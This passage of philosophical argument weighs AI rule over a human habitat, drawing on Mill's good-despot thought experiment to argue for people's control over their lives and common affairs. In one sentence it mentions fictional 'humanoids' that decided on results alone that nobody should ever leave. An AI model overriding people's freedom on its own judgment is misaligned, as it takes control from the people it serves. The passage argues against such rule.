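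An appeal to results also makes a right to leave less secure. If only results count, the AI should let people go while the settlement does well and stop them when it does badly. The humanoids reasoned this way and concluded that nobody should ever go. A defender of AI rule who wants people to be free to leave even when leaving is unwise has to value their control over their own lives for its own sake, at least a little. The defender will then find it hard to explain why people's control over their common affairs should count for nothing.

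In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill imagined a good despot who managed every public matter well and asked, "What sort of human beings can be formed under such a regimen?" He expected them to become passive, because people who can't affect public decisions have little reason to think about them. Mill had no evidence about societies as comfortable as the habitat, whose residents might put their energy into music, science or their friends. But if he was right, an AI that cared how its people turned out would have a reason to let them make decisions together, including some bad ones.
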